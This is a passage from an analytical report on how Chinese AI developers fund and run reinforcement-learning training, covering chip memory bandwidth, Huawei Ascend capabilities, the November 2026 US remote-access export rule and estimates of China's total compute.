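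Dividing the price of a run by these shares gives the implied research budget. With Denain and Wu's original figures, a $300,000 run implies a budget of $1.3 million at MiniMax's share, $2.4 million at Z.ai's and $3.1 million at OpenAI's. A $50 million run implies $220 million, $410 million and $520 million, respectively.

The method can easily mislead if applied only to R1's reasoning training, which cost about $300,000, because Denain and Wu's final runs include pretraining. Adding V3's pretraining brings the cost to about $5.6 million, which implies a research budget of $25 million to $58 million.

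Spending on experiments also doesn't rise in proportion to the cost of the final run. A developer can afford ten full-size trials of a $300,000 run, which would cost $3 million. For a $50 million run, the developer would instead test at a small scale and extrapolate, so the larger run might need proportionally less experimentation. But a company that can pay for such a run probably has more ideas to test. The shares are also averages over everything a company worked on in about a year, including speech and video at MiniMax, and some experiments serve several later models.

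So there is no reliable multiplier for reinforcement learning alone, but a developer that could afford only enough chips for one final run would be unlikely to get a good model from it.

### What followers can learn without a teacher

Denain and Wu reason that a company behind the leaders should be able to skip some experiments because the leaders have already found out what works, so final runs should take a larger share of its research compute. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share.

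MiniMax's final-run share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. Without them it falls to 12.2%, although this is somewhat too low because the research total still includes work on video. The share is also ambiguous, because a follower could have a high one either because it doesn't need many experiments or because it can't afford them. Either explanation could account for why OpenAI spent 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs but about 41 times as much on everything else. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

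Even if followers need fewer experiments, losing a teacher model wouldn't take away most of what they learn. The methods are often public, as with DeepSeek's GRPO and MiniMax's CISPO. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) adds that researchers change jobs and talk to each other, and that knowing something is possible encourages others to try it. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less training compute. But this knowledge also flows from followers to leaders, and Epoch AI doubts that it could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

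A developer that downloads another company's open-weight model can study it or continue training it without paying for pretraining. It can also use the model as a teacher, as Nvidia did with DeepSeek-R1. That would no longer be teacher-free training, but the developer wouldn't need an account with the company that made the model. A Chinese developer cut off from American models could still learn from the best open Chinese ones, though it would learn little that those models can't already do.

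A blocked developer loses access to the outputs of closed models. Epoch AI guesses that training on a stronger model's outputs makes compute go several times further, enough to narrow a tenfold gap but not to close it. The evidence is uneven. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the savings in pretraining compute were several-fold on a graduate-level science test and more than a hundredfold on a maths test. Olmo 3, trained partly by distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens, but not all of that gain came from distillation. Epoch AI also expects developers behind the frontier to need their own large-scale reinforcement learning even with a teacher.

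Suppose working without a teacher model takes three times as much compute, and a developer with MiniMax's budget of $141 million loses its teacher. If the teacher had helped only with final runs, the cost of those runs would rise from $32 million to $96 million, and the whole budget would rise by 45%. If it had also helped equally with experiments and data generation, the whole budget would triple to $423 million. The extra demand for chips therefore depends mostly on how much the developer used the teacher outside the final runs, which no company has disclosed.

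### Research and customers in the newer accounts

The two companies have since published new figures, in MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) and Z.ai's announcement for the same period. All three report research costs separately from the cost of serving customers, but none separates final training runs from experiments. MiniMax counts training, fine-tuning and experiments as research. Running models for customers made up more than 90% of its cost of sales in each year the prospectus covers.

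| Company and period | Research and development | Cost of sales | Cost of sales as share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, 2024 | $189 million | $27 million | 12% |
| MiniMax, 2025 | $253 million | $59 million | 19% |
| MiniMax, first half of 2025 | $124 million | $27 million | 18% |
| MiniMax, first half of 2026 | $297 million | $96 million | 24% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | RMB 1,595 million | RMB 95 million | 6% |
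| Z.ai, first half of 2026 | RMB 2,131 million | RMB 702 million | 25% |

Research costs include salaries, but subtracting each company's entire payroll, including staff outside research, still leaves $228 million at MiniMax and RMB 1.65 billion at Z.ai for the first half of 2026. The same subtraction for Z.ai a year earlier leaves RMB 1.1 billion, close to the RMB 1.15 billion in computing fees that GF Securities reports, so the remainder is probably mostly compute. If so, about 70% of both companies' compute spending went to research and about 30% to serving customers.

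The part that serves customers is growing faster. Z.ai's cost of sales rose more than sevenfold in a year, mainly because of computing fees, while its research spending rose by a third. At MiniMax, both grew quickly. MiniMax attributes its $173 million rise in research spending mainly to cloud services for training. At an annual rate, that rise is larger than the $282 million increase in the harsher of the two examples above. The company could thus pay for a very large increase in research, although rising compute prices would mean that it got fewer extra chips than the same money would have bought at earlier prices.

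Money is also unlikely to be the main limit in the near future. Z.ai raised about RMB 27 billion from a share sale in July 2026, nearly 13 times what it had spent on research in the previous half-year. MiniMax raised about $2 billion that month and has set aside $1.6 billion of it for AI infrastructure and research by the end of 2027, according to its *Revision of Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026). That would add about $93 million a month to research spending that had averaged $49 million.

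It is less clear whether the companies can rent enough chips with this money. MiniMax raised the ceiling on its 2026 purchases from Alibaba Cloud from $115 million to $300 million, after using $76 million in the first half. It evidently expected Alibaba to have the capacity. But the ceiling exists because Alibaba is a shareholder, so it doesn't guarantee chips, and it covers serving customers as well as training. Z.ai's advance payments, mainly for computing services, grew from RMB 0.12 billion to RMB 1.24 billion in six months. It may have been reserving capacity that it feared would run short, or its suppliers may have demanded payment earlier.

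American budgets are still much larger. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's total compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before. MiniMax's plan would bring its research spending, including salaries, to about $1.7 billion a year, less than half of what Anthropic spent on training alone in 2025.

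## Which chips reinforcement learning can run on

The US export rules rate chips mainly by how fast they do arithmetic, which is a good measure of how useful a chip is for pretraining. Reinforcement learning needs arithmetic too, but much of the time goes to generating attempts at problems, where memory speed usually matters more. A chip that counts as weak under the rules can therefore be good at a large part of reinforcement learning.

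### Why memory limits generation

A model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read every weight in use from its memory, yet it does only about two operations with each. Take a model with 14 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each. Its weights fill 28 GB, and an H800's memory can deliver 3,350 GB a second, so for a single attempt

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token = 3,350 ÷ 28 ≈ 120

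At that speed the chip does about 3.3 trillion operations a second, a third of 1% of its peak.

With batching, the chip reads the weights once and uses them for the next token of many attempts, so running 32 attempts together gives almost 32 times the output of running one. If the weights were all the chip had to read, output would keep rising almost in proportion up to about 300 attempts on an H800, when the arithmetic would start to take longer than the reading.

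But each attempt also has a key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for all its earlier tokens. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) points out that attempts share the weights but not these caches. In Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, the cache for 8,000 tokens takes about 1.3 GB. An H800 has 80 GB of memory, enough for the weights and the caches of 39 such attempts. It then reads 79 GB to write one token for each attempt, and produces about 1,700 tokens a second in total. Attempts this long fill the chip's memory well before they use all its capacity for arithmetic.

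A large batch also slows each attempt, here from about 114 tokens a second to 42. The longest attempt then takes longer to finish, which can delay the whole step.

Updating the model differs from generating attempts because the training program processes all the tokens of a finished attempt together, so each weight it reads is used for thousands of tokens. In *CTRL*, Yang, Li and Wen (2026) measured both jobs on H100s. The chip's main arithmetic units were active 10% of the time during generation and 56% during updates, and the updates used only 26% of the memory bandwidth.

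Generating answers took longer than updating the model in seven of the eight test workloads. When Qwen3-14B wrote long solutions on H100s, generation took 55% of each training step and updating took 44%. With an 8-billion-parameter model on A800s, generation took 70% and updating took 28%. Updating took longer only on a set of short programming tasks, where answers averaged 70 tokens.

### Keeping the chips busy

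In the simplest design, called synchronous, all the chips generate attempts, then all of them update the model. Every attempt comes from the current model, but many chips sit idle towards the end of generation while the longest attempts finish. In the H100 runs, half the attempts were shorter than about 7,500 tokens, while 14% reached the 16,384-token limit. By the calculation above, an H800 with one attempt left produces about 7% as much as it does with a full batch.

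A developer can instead give the two jobs to separate groups of chips. *RollArt* (2025) describes clusters in which H20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, write the attempts and H800s update the model. If the groups still take turns, expensive chips sit idle while new weights cross the network or a slow software task finishes. In an asynchronous design, both groups work at once, so the generating chips use a slightly outdated model. Developers limit how outdated it can be because learning from old attempts can harm training.

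Even then, one group of chips often sits idle while waiting for the other. When Yang and colleagues split four H100s into two pairs, the chips were active 83% of the time. Running both jobs on every chip at once raised this to 96%, and training was 1.10 to 1.26 times as fast as when the jobs took turns. Training normally keeps 16 bytes of data per parameter, or 224 GB for a 14-billion-parameter model, so to fit both jobs on the chips, the researchers moved most of that data to the host computer's ordinary memory.

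DeepSeek lets more urgent jobs interrupt the generation of attempts. It records each token as the model writes it, so an attempt can resume after an interruption or a hardware failure. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that restarting interrupted attempts from scratch would teach the model to write shorter answers, because short attempts are more likely to finish before an interruption. This system lets a developer generate attempts on spare or unreliable chips.

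Generation and training also have to agree numerically. Computers round their results, and the two programs often add the same numbers in different orders, so their results differ slightly. This mismatch makes an update respond partly to a change in the model that never happened. ScaleRL's 32-bit fix reduced the mismatch. DeepSeek went further and wrote software that gives bit-for-bit identical results in generation and training, and it aligned its programming tools with Nvidia's to check those results. Such agreement would probably be harder to reach in a run that generated on Huawei chips and updated on Nvidia ones.

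### The chips compared

The table lists each chip's main specifications. The last column gives the maximum number of tokens per second the chip could generate in the Qwen3-14B example, with its memory full of 8,000-token attempts.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Memory bandwidth | Memory | Interconnect | Generation limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 989 trillion | 3.35 TB/s | 80 GB | 400 GB/s | 1,700 |
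| H100 | 989 trillion | 3.35 TB/s | 80 GB | 900 GB/s | 1,700 |
| H200 | 989 trillion | 4.8 TB/s | 141 GB | 900 GB/s | 2,900 |
| H20 | 148 trillion | 4.0 TB/s | 96 GB | 900 GB/s | 2,200 |
| B300 (Blackwell) | 2,250 trillion | 8.0 TB/s | 288 GB | 1,800 GB/s | 5,500 |
| Ascend 910C | 800 trillion | 3.2 TB/s | 128 GB | 800 GB/s | 1,900 |
| Ascend 950PR | about 500 trillion | 1.4 TB/s | 112 GB | 2,000 GB/s | 800 |
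| Ascend 950DT | about 500 trillion | 4.0 TB/s | 144 GB | 2,000 GB/s | 2,500 |

The Nvidia figures are the company's published specifications. Most of Huawei's come from a speech by its executive Eric Xu, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025). The 910C's speed and memory come from Tom's Hardware, and the 950PR's memory, as shipped, comes from TrendForce. Xu gave the 950 chips' speed as 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which normally means half as many at 16 bits. Some tests used a slower H800. *AReaL-Hex* (2025) used one with 756 trillion operations per second and 2 TB/s of memory bandwidth, which matches the plug-in card version.

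The export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,400, and the H100 about 15,800. TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, which is why the H20 can have 15% of the H100's TPP and still generate about 1.3 times as many tokens in this example.

The H20 is much worse at updates. A rough calculation shows what it could add to a cluster. Suppose each token takes 8 operations per parameter to score and train on, the chips reach 40% of their peak speed on that work, and generation runs at the limits in the table:

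| Cluster | Tokens written and trained on per second |
|---|---|
| 10 H20s | 4,200 |
| 10 H800s | 11,000 |
| 20 H800s | 23,000 |
| 10 H800s and 10 H20s | 26,000 |

In the mixed cluster, the H20s only generate text, while the H800s handle all the model updates and generate text in their remaining time. A developer that already has H800s gains slightly more from adding H20s than from adding the same number of H800s, but H20s alone would be a poor choice.

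The result depends on attempts being long. When they are short, their caches are small enough for a chip to fit hundreds of attempts into a batch, but the H20's arithmetic speed becomes the limit at a batch of about 37. Real clusters also lose time that the calculation leaves out. For example, the longest attempts should ideally go to the fastest chips, but their length can't be known in advance. Even so, price may favour a mixed cluster. *AReaL-Hex* compared clusters under equal budgets, with 56 mixed chips in one and 24 H800s in the other.

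Larger models also need fast connections between chips. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so many chips have to share it and exchange data for every token. DeepSeek calculates that 1 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth is enough for about 6 trillion operations a second if the chips compute and communicate at the same time. At that ratio, a 950DT would need around 160 GB/s, far less than the 2,000 GB/s Huawei advertises. DeepSeek tested its method for doing both at once on Nvidia and Ascend chips, and reports that it made time-sensitive work, such as generating a model's attempts at problems, up to 1.96 times as fast.

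### Training on Huawei's chips

Huawei has trained its own models on Ascend chips since before the 950 series. It pretrained Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 chips. At 6 operations per parameter per token, pretraining took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports utilisation of more than 52%. Huawei then trained the model by reinforcement learning, also on Ascend. For a related model, *Pangu Embedded* (2025) describes training on 1,024 chips and a scheduling method that roughly halved the delays from the slowest attempts.

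Published speeds for reinforcement learning on Ascend chips are rare and depend heavily on software. *MindSpeed RL* (2025) describes a training system tested on 384 Ascend chips. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) compared that system with a newer one on the older Ascend 910B. The newer system processed 33 tokens per second per chip on 48 chips, about five times the rate of MindSpeed RL on 64 chips.

The largest model in those tests had 32 billion parameters. Even if the figure of 33 tokens is for that model, it implies only about 10 trillion operations a second, or roughly 3% of a 910B's peak. R1-Zero's run on H800s reached 2% to 6% of peak, so low utilisation in reinforcement learning is not unique to Huawei's chips.

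In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips but had not managed a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. The company went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. Together with Huawei's success with Pangu, this suggests that the chips were capable of such training but hard for an outside developer to use with a different model and its own software.

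It is unclear how much had changed by V4's release in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend processors to train the model. Quartz (2026) wrote that Huawei acknowledged a role in the training, but that the split between Huawei and Nvidia chips was unknown. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In*, DeepSeek also warned that V4's throughput might suffer until Huawei shipped 950PR systems at scale in the second half of the year, but that limit applies to serving the model rather than training it.

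The published weights of V4-Flash (the smaller V4 model) and Moonshot's Kimi K3 are good evidence that both sets of weights were first created on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Developers fill a model with random numbers before training, and those numbers depend on the hardware that generates them. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* found traces of these numbers in both models that matched Blackwell chips, and reproduced the match on real ones. This makes training on Blackwell likely but doesn't prove it, and it doesn't rule out Ascend chips for later stages such as writing attempts.

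An outside team has since trained V4 further on Ascend. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) adapted both V4 models to operations research, a branch of applied mathematics, by adjusting all their parameters. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reported that the Shenzhen government put the size of the cluster at 1,000 chips. The team used further pretraining and worked examples, and left reinforcement learning on agent tasks for future work. The project therefore shows that Ascend chips can handle updates to a very large model, but does not test them on reinforcement learning. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported that Chinese chipmakers had done well in inference but were still struggling with training.

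Software for Huawei's Ascend chips has improved quickly in recent months. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its main programming tools. In December it published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

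MiniMax says its M4 model generates 1,589 tokens a second on each 950DT, Huawei's newest chip, matching rival models on Nvidia's GB300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). The models differ, so some of that speed may come from M4's design rather than the chip. M4 also moves part of its key-value cache to solid-state drives to save the chip's memory. Still, generating attempts for reinforcement learning is this kind of work, and Huawei's chip does it at a useful speed.

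DeepSeek's next model, V5, may be the real test of Huawei's Ascend chips. The Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported in November, citing industry sources, that DeepSeek plans to train V5 on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, writes that the Ascend 950 is the planned core hardware and that training is planned for 2027. According to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), the first cluster built on the 950DT opened only in November 2026 and is meant for customers outside China.

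### Generating attempts in several places

In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate the model's attempts at problems need to communicate far less with the rest of the cluster than chips doing pretraining. They receive new weights from time to time and send back text, so they can be in another building or another country.

Each batch in R1-Zero's run had 8,192 attempts, which would add up to about 0.26 GB of traffic at 8,000 tokens per attempt and 4 bytes per token. The weights are a larger load, at 671 GB if stored at one byte per parameter. Sending them over the 1.5 GB/s link that *AReaL-Hex* had between its H20 and H800 machines would take about seven and a half minutes, and R1-Zero's run averaged 18 minutes per batch. A remote site could therefore keep up, provided it continued generating attempts with the old weights while the new ones arrived.

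The American company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 in roughly this way in 2025. Contributors in different places generated the attempts on their own chips, and a central cluster updated the model. The model had 32 billion parameters and started from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which could already reason, so the run is evidence that the method works but little evidence about whether it could train a frontier model from a base model. For long agent tasks, the remote sites would also need the software environments or fast connections to them.

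A developer could use this approach to combine several small data centres that would be of little use for pretraining. The updates would still need a central group of well-connected chips.

### Looser on arithmetic, tighter on memory

Reinforcement learning makes a developer less dependent on the chips with the fastest arithmetic. The developer can do more than half the work on H20s or similar chips, at several sites if necessary, and reserve its best chips for updating the model. Huawei's 950DT looks competitive on paper for the work that doesn't need the best chips. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar.

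However, fast memory is the hardest part for Huawei to get. The 950DT and Nvidia's data-centre chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, and Epoch AI considers its supply the main limit on Huawei's production in 2026. Probably for that reason, Huawei gave the 950PR slower memory. In the example above, the 950PR can generate only about a third as many tokens as the 950DT. Longer attempts make the problem worse because their caches take up more memory. Epoch AI also thinks Ascend chips fall further behind Nvidia's in practice than their specifications suggest, because Huawei's software is less mature.

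Developers also still have to pretrain the base model, where arithmetic matters most.

The shift therefore most helps developers that already have enough Nvidia chips for pretraining and updates and can add H20s or 950DTs to generate attempts. Developers with only Huawei chips gain less. They can run reinforcement learning on those chips, as Huawei has, but no developer has yet disclosed a full reinforcement-learning run for a frontier model on Ascend alone, and every additional 950DT needs the memory in shortest supply.

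## What the export rules restrict and what computing power Chinese developers have

For four years, US export rules restricted where companies could ship advanced chips, but Chinese developers could still rent the same chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts renting too. By then, rented chips may have been the largest source of Chinese computing power, so the details of the rule affect how much reinforcement learning Chinese developers can do.

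### The chips each rule removed or let back

BIS's first rule, in October 2022, restricted chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast links to other chips. It stopped Nvidia from selling China the A100 and the newer H100. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, with slower links but about the same arithmetic speed, and sold them to Chinese customers for a year.

In October 2023 BIS closed this gap. It kept the licence requirement for all of China and extended it to more chips, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The A800 and H800 now needed licences, so Nvidia designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H800's arithmetic speed but very fast memory.

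The Biden administration's last rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have gone much further. It set out a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. But in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS told its officials not to enforce it (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*), so the rule never took any chips off the market. On the same day, BIS warned companies that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could violate US export controls.

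The United States required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. China then restricted H20 imports itself, and sales did not resume, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

In December 2025 the United States decided to allow sales of the H200, a much faster chip. BIS had presumed it would refuse such licences, but from 15 January 2026 it judged them case by case, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of about 4,800 GB/s, but Nvidia's B300 exceeds both limits. A laboratory in the United States has to test the chips, and buyers have to screen out unauthorised remote users. According to Pillsbury, another law firm, shipments of a chip to China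 also can't exceed half of what its maker ships to American customers.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites some researchers' estimates that the policy would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s. That is more than twice the number of chips in that class that the Institute expected Chinese factories to make during the year. But Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November.

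American licence conditions may explain part of the difference, and Beijing may also have held back purchases, as it did with the H20. The published figures don't separate the two causes.

The table shows how many of each chip Chinese customers bought legally. The H200 figure is Grunewald's, and the others are estimates from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, measured by peak speed on 8-bit numbers.

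| Chip | When Nvidia could sell it to China | Number bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | After October 2023, until April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| H200 | Since December 2025, with a licence | 40,000 | 40,000 |

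The last column greatly understates what the H20s can do in reinforcement learning. Based on the earlier comparison of the two chips, 1.5 million H20s match about 1.9 million H100s at generating long attempts.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS had long held that renting out computing power was not an export. It said so in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and again in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy H100s and rent them to a Chinese company that couldn't legally import them.

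Attention to this gap grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by August 2026 a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that in November Nvidia was also holding its overseas cloud partners to a 51% non-Chinese quota. The new rule came about a week later, and BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

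The main provision of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers advanced chips sent to data centres outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centres will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a company headquartered in China, or to one whose ultimate parent is. The same applies to Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the chips' individual ratings. The Bureau will consider applications case by case, so the rule does not ban rentals above this threshold outright.

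The rule adds up a customer's chips across "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing them between two connected buildings. Morrison Foerster describe linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The rule also applies to chips that left the United States before November. Starting to rent them to a Chinese company above the limit requires a licence, even if their owner had no part in the original export. The rule still applies when American chips are put into a foreign-made server, however small their share of the server's value.

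Data centres already providing Chinese companies with more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". That threat is weaker for an operator not planning to buy more American chips. Morrison Foerster call some of the rule's statements about whether earlier deployments were legal contestable, so an operator might challenge them.

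The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users. A company such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok, could keep large clusters abroad for this purpose. But chips that can run a recommender can often also train a language model, so BIS would need to know what the company was running on them.

A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers these countries more likely than others to pass chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). BIS can add countries to the list, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties.

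The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. A factory has to presume that an advanced chip is restricted, and it now has fewer ways to show otherwise. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out. This leaves a large gap in the export rules, which apply only to chips that leave the country or change use abroad.

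### What a developer can do below the limit

With each H100 rated at 15,824 TPP, the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

An H800 has the same rating. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for R1's reinforcement learning, and MiniMax used 512 for M1. That many H800s add up to 8.1 million TPP, about two-thirds of the limit. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3 add up to 32 million TPP, almost three times the limit.

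In a 30-day month, 758 chips provide about 546,000 GPU-hours. The table shows how long different jobs would take at the limit if the work were spread evenly across the chips. The hours for V4-Pro and Grok 4 are calculated as if each chip did as much work per hour as in V3's pretraining. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, gives 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4's training, and the Grok 4 hours are based on that figure.

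| Job | GPU-hours | Time at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero's reinforcement learning | 101,000 | 6 days |
| R1, all reasoning training | 147,000 | 8 days |
| MiniMax-M1's reinforcement learning | 260,000 | 14 days |
| DeepSeek-V3's pretraining | 2.66 million | 5 months |
| Kimi K3's reinforcement learning (speculative) | 2.7 million | 5 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining | 7.8 million | 14 months |
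| Grok 4, all training | 400 million | 61 years |

A developer with its own base model or an open one could therefore repeat R1-Zero's run more than five times in a month on rented chips without anyone needing a new licence. Even if experiments and failed runs took ten times as much compute as the final run, the whole project would take about two months. Training a competitive base model would take too long to be practical.

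But the limit is tight by 2026 standards. MiniMax spent about $228 million on research in the first half of the year, excluding payroll. At $2 per chip per hour, that would rent around 26,000 H800s for the whole six months, about 35 times the limit. Chip prices have risen and some of the money went on other things, but MiniMax clearly uses far more than the 758 chips the limit allows. Kimi K3's reinforcement learning alone would occupy the permitted chips for five months, according to a speculative estimate that leaves out all its experiments.

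The type of chip also affects how much a developer can do within the limit. A B300 has a TPP of at least 36,000, so the limit allows at most 333 of them. Because their memory is faster, those 333 could still generate about 40% more tokens than 758 H100s in the earlier Qwen3-14B example. If H20s were counted only by their TPP of about 2,400, a developer could rent about 5,000 of them and generate almost nine times as many tokens as with the H100s. The H20 case is mostly theoretical, since Nvidia made the chip for customers in China and overseas data centres have little reason to own it.

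A developer might also rent from several unconnected providers. Each could stay below 758 H100s, generate attempts with the current model and send back the text, as INTELLECT-2's contributors did. But the developer's own software would coordinate the sites, and it is unclear whether that would make them "linked". The law firm Morrison Foerster apparently considers this unsettled, since it advises the industry to comment on how the rule adds up sites.

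It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. BIS describes the restricted compute as going to "an entity" in one place and to "companies" in another. If the limit applies to them together, eight start-ups renting 100 H100s each would put a data centre over it, even though none of them could do much with 100 chips alone.

### How much computing power China has

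ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's count, the leading chip designers have sold about 20 million worldwide, so China's share is roughly an eighth or slightly more. The figures mostly cover chips up to the end of 2025.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
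| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analysis estimated the total from the compute that Chinese models need for training and for serving customers, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk says the two analysts did not compare notes until they had finished. Two estimates this uncertain could still easily agree by chance, and ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude. However, the range for the total runs from the sum of the four lowest figures to the sum of the four highest, so the true 90% range is narrower if the errors are independent.

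This is far more computing power than the runs in the table above needed. Chips equal to 2.8 million H100s could supply R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours in about two minutes. But many companies share these chips and also use them to serve customers and run recommender systems. ChinaTalk does not divide the total among developers, so it gives little indication of how much DeepSeek or Moonshot can use.

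**Legal purchases** are the easiest part to estimate because the sellers are publicly traded companies that publish their sales. Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide and did not design specifically for China.

**Chinese-made chips** amount to 904,000 H100-equivalents, about 700,000 of them from Huawei. Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, has sold some 470,000 chips, but they add only about 70,000 H100-equivalents. Baidu, Cambricon and Hygon follow with smaller amounts. The number of chips is fairly well known, but how much useful work the chips do is less certain.

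**Smuggled chips** are harder to count. Epoch AI's estimate, which is higher than ChinaTalk's, is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods. The first started with court cases and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or were diverted. Epoch AI adjusted that figure for false allegations and undetected smuggling, with a central guess that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, and got 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales and gave about 700,000.

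The two methods share some of the same cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The combined figure is close to the higher of the two partly because Epoch AI averaged two skewed distributions. Epoch AI's estimate differs from ChinaTalk's mostly because it assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwells, each equivalent to two or more H100s. For 2024 alone, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had estimated 140,000 smuggled chips, which would have supplied from 1% to 40% of the training compute that China acquired that year.

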